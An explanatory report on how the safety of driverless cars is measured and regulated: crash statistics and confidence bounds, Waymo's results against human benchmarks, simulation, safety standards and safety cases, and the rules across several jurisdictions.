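Nobody can learn the reasons for a human driver's decisions by examining the driver's brain, either. An examiner watches a learner drive for about half an hour, and after that insurers and courts go by the driver's record. If that is good enough for people, an assessor could judge a driving system by its crashes per mile without examining its weights.

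But one person's record proves very little about how safely they drive. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, puts the US death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles, or about one death per 108 such lifetimes. Almost any driver, good or bad, will go a lifetime without killing anyone. People trust new drivers mainly because they know a lot about drivers in general, and they know less about how a new software release will behave.

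Cars in a fleet also share faults. One person misjudging a stopped school bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so, but Waymo's faulty release put the same mistake into thousands of cars. The company could then correct all of them within two weeks, which would be impossible with human drivers. Human errors are also more familiar. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, and police know when and where to look for drunk drivers. By contrast, few parents at a bus stop would guess that a waiting car might start moving to get out of the bus's way.

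A fleet's record can still be good evidence, since a fleet drives far more miles than any person. But the record has to include enough miles to support the claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has a chance p of failure. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence:

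(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3.

Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial in which a death could occur. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show that its death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it would need about 16 months at that pace. The human rate has since been higher in some years. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the requirement to 224 million miles.

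Waymo's record does include a death, however. *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Crash rates include such cases regardless of who was at fault. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

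The same rule applies to school buses. To show that the cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation, or about 4,700 with one. Even that rate may be too high, because a fleet that met 200 stopped buses a day would illegally pass one every five days.

These calculations assume that every trial tests the same thing. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, calls this "invariance in a system and the way it is used" (quoted in Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post). If a company collects its 3,000 clean encounters over six software releases, the current release may have only 500 of them, which alone rule out only failure rates above 0.6%.

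### Waymo's record against human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
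|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which numbered 88 instead of 169 and make up nearly half of the total.

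A rate of 0.67 per million miles comes to about 182 injury crashes. Chance alone could move that count by about 27 either way, which puts the reduction between 80% and 85%. Intervals for single crash types are wider. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, reports that injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

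These intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark. Waymo builds it from police reports and estimates of miles driven, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%.

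In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 736 accounts of crashes that companies had reported to the government between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22% of them. These included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Their rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers (interval 60% to 75%), and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

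The injury results are close overall but differ widely for San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Correcting Teoh and colleagues' figure for unreported crashes in the same way raises it to about 1.87. Waymo's rate in the city is 64% below that figure, compared with 90% below its own benchmark. Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle because it reflects where its cars drive, but the 90% is partly a product of that choice.

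### Objections to the benchmark

Driverless cars often travel empty, which makes a crash less likely to injure someone but doesn't change how often the cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes from all companies that involved an injury, an open airbag or a tow. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with people on board, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo's airbags open even when the car is empty, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

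Some critics cited by Infobae argue that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims are the best evidence against this. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars in the comparison, from model years 2018 to 2021. Cars built since then may brake better, though.

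The human benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough estimate, if drunk or distracted drivers caused half of the benchmark's injury crashes in a negligible share of its miles, everyone else's rate would be about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 64% lower. But Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe".

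These results do not carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early study in San Francisco, found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi service.

### Why Tesla's supervised miles answer another question

Most of Tesla's miles with Full Self-Driving have a person at the wheel, so their crash rate measures the software and the driver together. Consider two systems that each crash once in a million miles:

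| | Dangerous error | Share the driver catches | Crash with driver | Crash without driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Every 1,000 miles | 99.9% | Every 1,000,000 miles | Every 1,000 miles |
| System B | Every 100,000 miles | 90% | Every 1,000,000 miles | Every 100,000 miles |

A and B look the same in the supervised record, although A would be 100 times as dangerous without a driver. The lower figure for B is realistic, because people pay less attention to software that rarely errs. Owners also decide when to switch the software on, and may drive themselves where it does badly.

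Tesla's driverless taxis could provide the relevant evidence, but outsiders can't calculate their crash rate without knowing how far the taxis drive. In July 2026, Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Waymo faced the same problem with its test drivers, so in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) it simulated what its cars would have done if the driver hadn't intervened, and counted the simulated collisions alongside the real ones. The 6.1 million supervised miles were enough to detect fairly large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but not of serious ones.

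### What a total hides

Waymo adds up miles from all its software releases. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles at two million a week. If it had doubled the rate of injury crashes, it would have added about 12 crashes and lowered the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 81%. A dangerous release could therefore have little visible effect on the overall figure.

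The total is also weak evidence about safety in new places. Waymo operates in more than ten cities, but its comparison covers five areas and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven much less. Insurers handle such gaps with credibility weighting, which mixes a fleet's own record with a more general rate. Suppose an insurer estimates the rate in a new city by giving half the weight to Waymo's city record (0.67 injury crashes per million miles) and half to the human benchmark (3.77). The starting estimate is (0.67 + 3.77)/2 = 2.2, and it falls only as the cars accumulate miles there without injury crashes. The weight of one half is a judgement about how similar the cities are, which is harder to justify for an opaque system because nobody can say which features of the old streets its networks relied on.

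Crash statistics also give little information about how the cars handle rare situations. If a situation occurs once in 10 million miles, the fleet has encountered it about 27 times. Even if the cars handled it without failing every time, their true failure rate could still be as high as 3/27, or about 11%, by the rule of three.

Violations that cause no crash, such as illegally passing a school bus or entering a closed freeway lane, do not count toward Waymo's crash rate. Koopman told Infobae that dashboards of totals can serve as public relations that play down such cases. Counting every contact, by contrast, overstates the danger by including very minor collisions. Infobae reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months under the federal definition. But in 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less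 than 1 mph.

A low crash rate also doesn't show how a car avoids crashes. Jang found that driverless cars were standing still in 65% of their sideswipes with vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. The driverless cars may have stopped as a precaution, or they may have stopped where they were in the way.

### Simulation as evidence

Simulation can test driving software in situations that are rare on the road. In one kind of test, engineers reconstruct a real crash and put the software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such tests are a good way to check whether the software makes the same mistakes as human drivers, but they can't reveal mistakes that only the software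 would make, because human crashes don't include them.

To estimate a crash rate, engineers need scenarios in realistic proportions, and most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling gets round this by making dangerous events more frequent and then giving each resulting crash less weight:

weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the test

For example, a driver might cut in sharply once every 10,000 miles in real traffic and once every 100 miles in the test. Each crash in the test therefore counts as 1/100 of a crash. If the car crashes five times in 100,000 simulated miles, the weighted count is 0.05 crashes, which gives an estimated rate of one crash in 2 million miles. Ordinary simulation would need 10 million miles to produce as many cut-ins.

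*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) tested this on simulated highways. The weighted rates for five types of crash matched those from ordinary simulation, within the study's margin of error. That supports the shortcut, but the study compared two simulations, so it doesn't show that either one resembles real driving.

Developers need separate tests to check whether a simulator matches real driving. They can start the simulator from a recorded scene and check whether the simulated drivers brake as often and leave the same gaps as the real ones did. They can also run the pedestrian detector on real and simulated images of the same street. If it misses 10% of the pedestrians in the real images and 2% in the simulated ones, the simulated pedestrians are too easy to detect.

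The most direct test is to predict a crash rate before a release and compare it with the actual rate on the road. Waymo uses its public crash record this way to check its process for approving software. If simulation predicts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about seven should occur in the first 10 million. If that prediction were correct, fifteen or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so a count that high would give engineers good reason to doubt the simulator. The same check barely works for deaths. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, a fleet would be involved in about one fatal crash per 50 million miles, so it would have a one-in-three chance of driving that far without any.

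## What safety standards and regulators ask for

Crash statistics come too late to inform the decision to put a new release on the road. For that decision, companies follow safety standards, most of them voluntary, and regulators use whatever legal powers they have.

### From a hazard to a line of code

ISO 26262 covers the electronics in ordinary cars. Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction and rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid that harm). Severity and controllability go up to 3, and exposure goes up to 4. A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. Adding the ratings gives the same result, with 7 for A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D. Failing to brake for the pedestrian at the van could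 kill her (3), city driving brings such situations constantly (4), and a driverless car has nobody to step in (3), so the hazard gets level D.

The level determines how rigorously engineers must work. They turn the hazard into a safety goal, the goal into software requirements and each requirement into code, then test every stage against the matching requirement. Atakishiyev and colleagues call this the V-model. In an anti-lock brake, a reviewer can find the few lines of code that implement "release pressure when the wheel locks", but no specific lines in a pedestrian detector implement "recognise a pedestrian". The detector's code multiplies and adds, and the same code would recognise dogs if it had different weights.

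Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, also fails for neural networks. It measures the share of the code that tests have run, which is useful in conventional software because a line that handles a locked wheel runs only when a wheel locks. A neural network typically carries out the same multiplications for every image, so one photograph of an empty car park can run nearly every line of the detector without testing whether it finds people.

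ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions, but a car may hit a pedestrian even when its computer has not malfunctioned. For example, the detector may give her a score of 0.35 when the threshold for detection is 0.50.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough, or from misuse the developer could have foreseen. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. They sort scenarios by whether each is hazardous and whether it is known, then try to shrink both hazardous groups. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, each hazard needs a quantitative acceptance criterion or validation target, but the standard doesn't supply the figures or give specific guidance on designing AI functions.

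ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification a step short of a full ISO standard, fills part of that gap. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the learned component, specify data that match them, and control how people collect and label the data. Developers must also justify their choice of network, test it on separate data and monitor it in use. If a requirement covers children at dusk, for example, developers should specify how many such images the training and test sets need.

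UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard has long lists of common mistakes and of topics the argument must address, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. Developers also choose indicators that would show during operation if one of their claims is false.

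AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, covers the part of the safety case about a learned component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument template and a list of required evidence. The safety requirements must always cover performance and robustness. AMLAS treats interpretability as a "soft constraint", which may matter for acceptance but becomes a safety requirement only if the developer can link it to a safety outcome.

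| Standard or method | Position on explanations | Where one would help |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No separate requirement, but tracing requirements to code presumes readable code | Finding the part that meets a requirement |
| ISO 21448 | Not required | Finding what in a scene triggers a failure |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | One of several properties to consider | Choosing and checking a network |
| UL 4600 | One possible kind of evidence | Supporting a claim in the safety case |
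| AMLAS | Optional unless linked to a safety outcome | Outputs that a person has to act on |

Regulators treat opacity as a risk. A United Nations working group has drafted a catalogue of 23 risks of AI in vehicles, including "blackbox behaviour", according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises the UN's papers on vehicle rules. For each risk, the draft cites ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks for ways to manage it. These methods may or may not involve explaining the network.

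### A safety case for a school bus

A safety case divides a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Take the claim "the car stays stopped for a school bus while the bus's signals are on". Suppose a company allows itself at most one failure in 10,000 stops, or ten in 100,000, and shares them out:

| Sub-claim | Failures allowed per 100,000 stops | Evidence | What an explanation would add |
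|---|---|---|---|
| The software recognises the bus and its signals | 5 | Detection tests sorted by light, angle and distance | Whether the network relies on the signals or on yellow paint |
| It remembers the signals when a lorry hides them | 2 | Closed-loop simulation with passing traffic | Where the software stores the signal and what can erase it |
| No other behaviour overrides the stop | 2 | Code review, or tests of everything that can move the car | Which behaviour would win, and why |
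| Remote staff can't release the car by mistake | 1 | Drills, and a second agent who confirms each answer | Little, since question and answer are in words |

The chance that at least one sub-claim fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, so the total stays within ten even if the failures are related.

The third sub-claim is easier to support when the component is readable. Suppose the last step before the controller is a written condition that holds the speed at zero while the signals are on. A reviewer can confirm that nothing downstream can override it, and a modest number of tests can confirm that the code runs as written. If a network instead weighs the bus against other traffic, the company has to show from observed behavior that the failure rate is below 2 in 100,000. By the rule of three, that takes 150,000 stops without a failure. A fleet that meets 200 stopped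 buses a day would need 750 school days, or about four school years, and the company would have changed the software many times by then.

Simulation can supply 150,000 stops much faster, but the safety case then needs an additional claim that simulated buses and traffic are close enough to real ones. The company could also limit where and when it claims its cars are safe, for instance by keeping them away from school streets at pick-up time. Outsiders can check that limit without knowing anything about the network.

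For the first sub-claim, engineers could cover the lights and the stop arm in test images. If the network still classifies the signals as active, it is probably relying on the bus's colour or shape, and may miss a school bus that looks different. Without such an explanation, the company would discover this weakness only if someone thought to collect test images of buses in other colours.

The case also needs to state when the company would withdraw the claim. If the failure rate is one in 10,000 stops, a fleet should expect one violation in its first 10,000 encounters, and would have four or more only about 2% of the time. The company could commit in advance to suspending operation near school buses if the fleet has four violations within those 10,000 encounters.

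The safety case should specify which evidence will no longer be valid when the software changes. In a safety case like this one, Waymo's change of prediction method in August 2025 would have invalidated the evidence for the third sub-claim, even if the rule about school buses had stayed the same.

### What the law requires

Regulators differ in whether they check a safety case before launch, and in what they can demand afterwards.

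| Place | Before launch | What companies must record, report or justify | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The company certifies its own vehicles | Crashes, safety defects and remedies | In force |
| California | State permits for testing, deployment and paid rides | Evidence for the permit, collisions in testing | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | A national authority approves the vehicle type | Safety case, safety management, event data, events in service | Not yet in force |
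| European Union | Type approval | Documents showing no unreasonable risk, safety management | In force |
| Britain | Government authorisation | Safety information and incident data | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| China | Type approval | Safety dossier, company's capability, event data | New standard applies from July 2027 |

In the United States, no government body approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that it meets the federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and mirrors. No federal standard sets how well an automated system must drive (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the data behind Tesla's certification, including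 how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards didn't apply (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). The inquiry concerns compliance with the federal standards, which a car could meet even if it failed to stop for a school bus.

US regulators mostly ask for explanations after something goes wrong, through recall reports and letters like the one NHTSA sent Waymo about school buses. The agency is also rewriting its voluntary guidance and plans to include a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until July 2027.

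Self-driving car companies in California need permits from the state's DMV, and a separate state commission licenses paid rides. The DMV can restrict a permit before anyone has found the cause of a failure, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. For years, the state's testing rules also required companies to report when a safety driver took over from the software and explain why. Many of the explanations were stock phrases such as "perception discrepancy", which met the requirement but gave engineers almost no useful information.

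### The UN rules and the countries that use them

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two versions of the same requirements. One is a global technical regulation, a template that countries can put into their own law. The United States, China, the EU and Britain all voted for it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries don't have to adopt the template, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that they are expected to start the process of adopting it, and to report why if they find they can't.

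The other version, Regulation 185, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. It isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both versions cover Level 3 and above. The manufacturer has to make a safety case, reviewed by an authority or assessor, showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It also needs an audited safety management system and evidence that any simulator used for testing is credible (UN News, 2026). The rules contain few fixed tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this a "safety assurance" approach, rather than one based on stated performance metrics.

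The careful-driver standard is vague. Proposed guidance would let manufacturers choose how to define a careful driver if they explain their choice, with no method presumed better than another (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). Much would then depend on the assessor's judgment. In a case like the Santa Monica crash, the assessor would have to decide whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there.

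EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles require documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime (EUR-Lex). The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, but most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars. Article 2 leaves them to vehicle law, and the Act requires the European Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Future type-approval rules could therefore require carmakers to make driving software interpretable, but the AI Act alone does not.

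Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, that of a "careful and competent" driver. A company has to take legal responsibility for how an authorised car drives, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. These inspectors would probably want explanations more than anyone else. The Act gives them powers to obtain evidence, but it can't make a network's reasons available.

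China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) describes three layers of checks: a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its safety dossier, and third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on roads. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that manufacturers must also tell users about the system's limits and their own responsibilities through manuals, websites and in-car displays.

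China has also gone further than most countries on access to crash data. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), its Supreme People's Court advised in September 2026 that courts may order manufacturers and operators to hand over complete event records when the courts need them to determine the cause of a crash. The guide also lists draft guidance on developing and testing end-to-end systems, open for comment until 10 December. A draft traffic law would require automated vehicles to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before entering production.

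None of these laws makes a faithful explanation of individual decisions a condition of approval.

### Should the law require explanations?

In October 2026, Japan warned at the UN that end-to-end systems offer limited visibility into their decisions, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs). It proposed identifying the problems first, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules. Kuznietsov and colleagues add that traceable decisions would allow a more accurate legal judgement of whether a company took due care and who should be liable.

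The contents of a car's log matter to anyone the car injures. If the log records that the software entered a closed lane after estimating a 30% chance that it was closed, a lawyer can ask why the company allowed that. If the log contains only camera images and a steering angle, the company may be the only party able to investigate, and it has a stake in what the investigation finds.

Others would rather regulate what the car does. The UN group that will develop the new rules further is mandated to keep them performance-based and neutral between technologies. The European Commission has tested measures that need no access to the software. In recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A regulator could track how often a fleet follows too closely without waiting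 for crashes. But following distance wouldn't have revealed the school-bus fault, and a company can train its software to do well on any measure or test it knows in advance.

The case against requiring explanations is strongest when a company could comply by supplying a sentence that merely sounds plausible. If a rule required only a stated reason, text like AutoVLA's would pass, although it had little influence on the planned path it usually agreed with. Such a rule might also reward companies for training their software to sound convincing. A stricter rule could require the planner to act on a readable list of objects. Mobileye's design would easily meet that requirement, but Tesla would have to rebuild its software, and the crash evidence doesn't show that cars are safe because of such a list.

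The Netherlands has proposed regulating manufacturers' processes by requiring a system for managing data, training, testing, changes and monitoring. This would avoid special tests for AI products and new approvals for model updates, which would suit developers that retrain often. However, an ordinary update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. A UN paper on AI in vehicles is stricter about updates and treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment before release (GlobalAutoRegs).

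A law could also require companies to keep the software's exact weights and recorded inputs, so that investigators could replay a decision and test which changes to the scene would alter it. This would work for any design and wouldn't depend on the company's own account. It would need fuller records than regulators have discussed so far. A May 2026 proposal for the UN rules specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs). Tesla's network may use 30 seconds of input, in which case seven seconds of images before the event wouldn't be enough to reproduce its decision.
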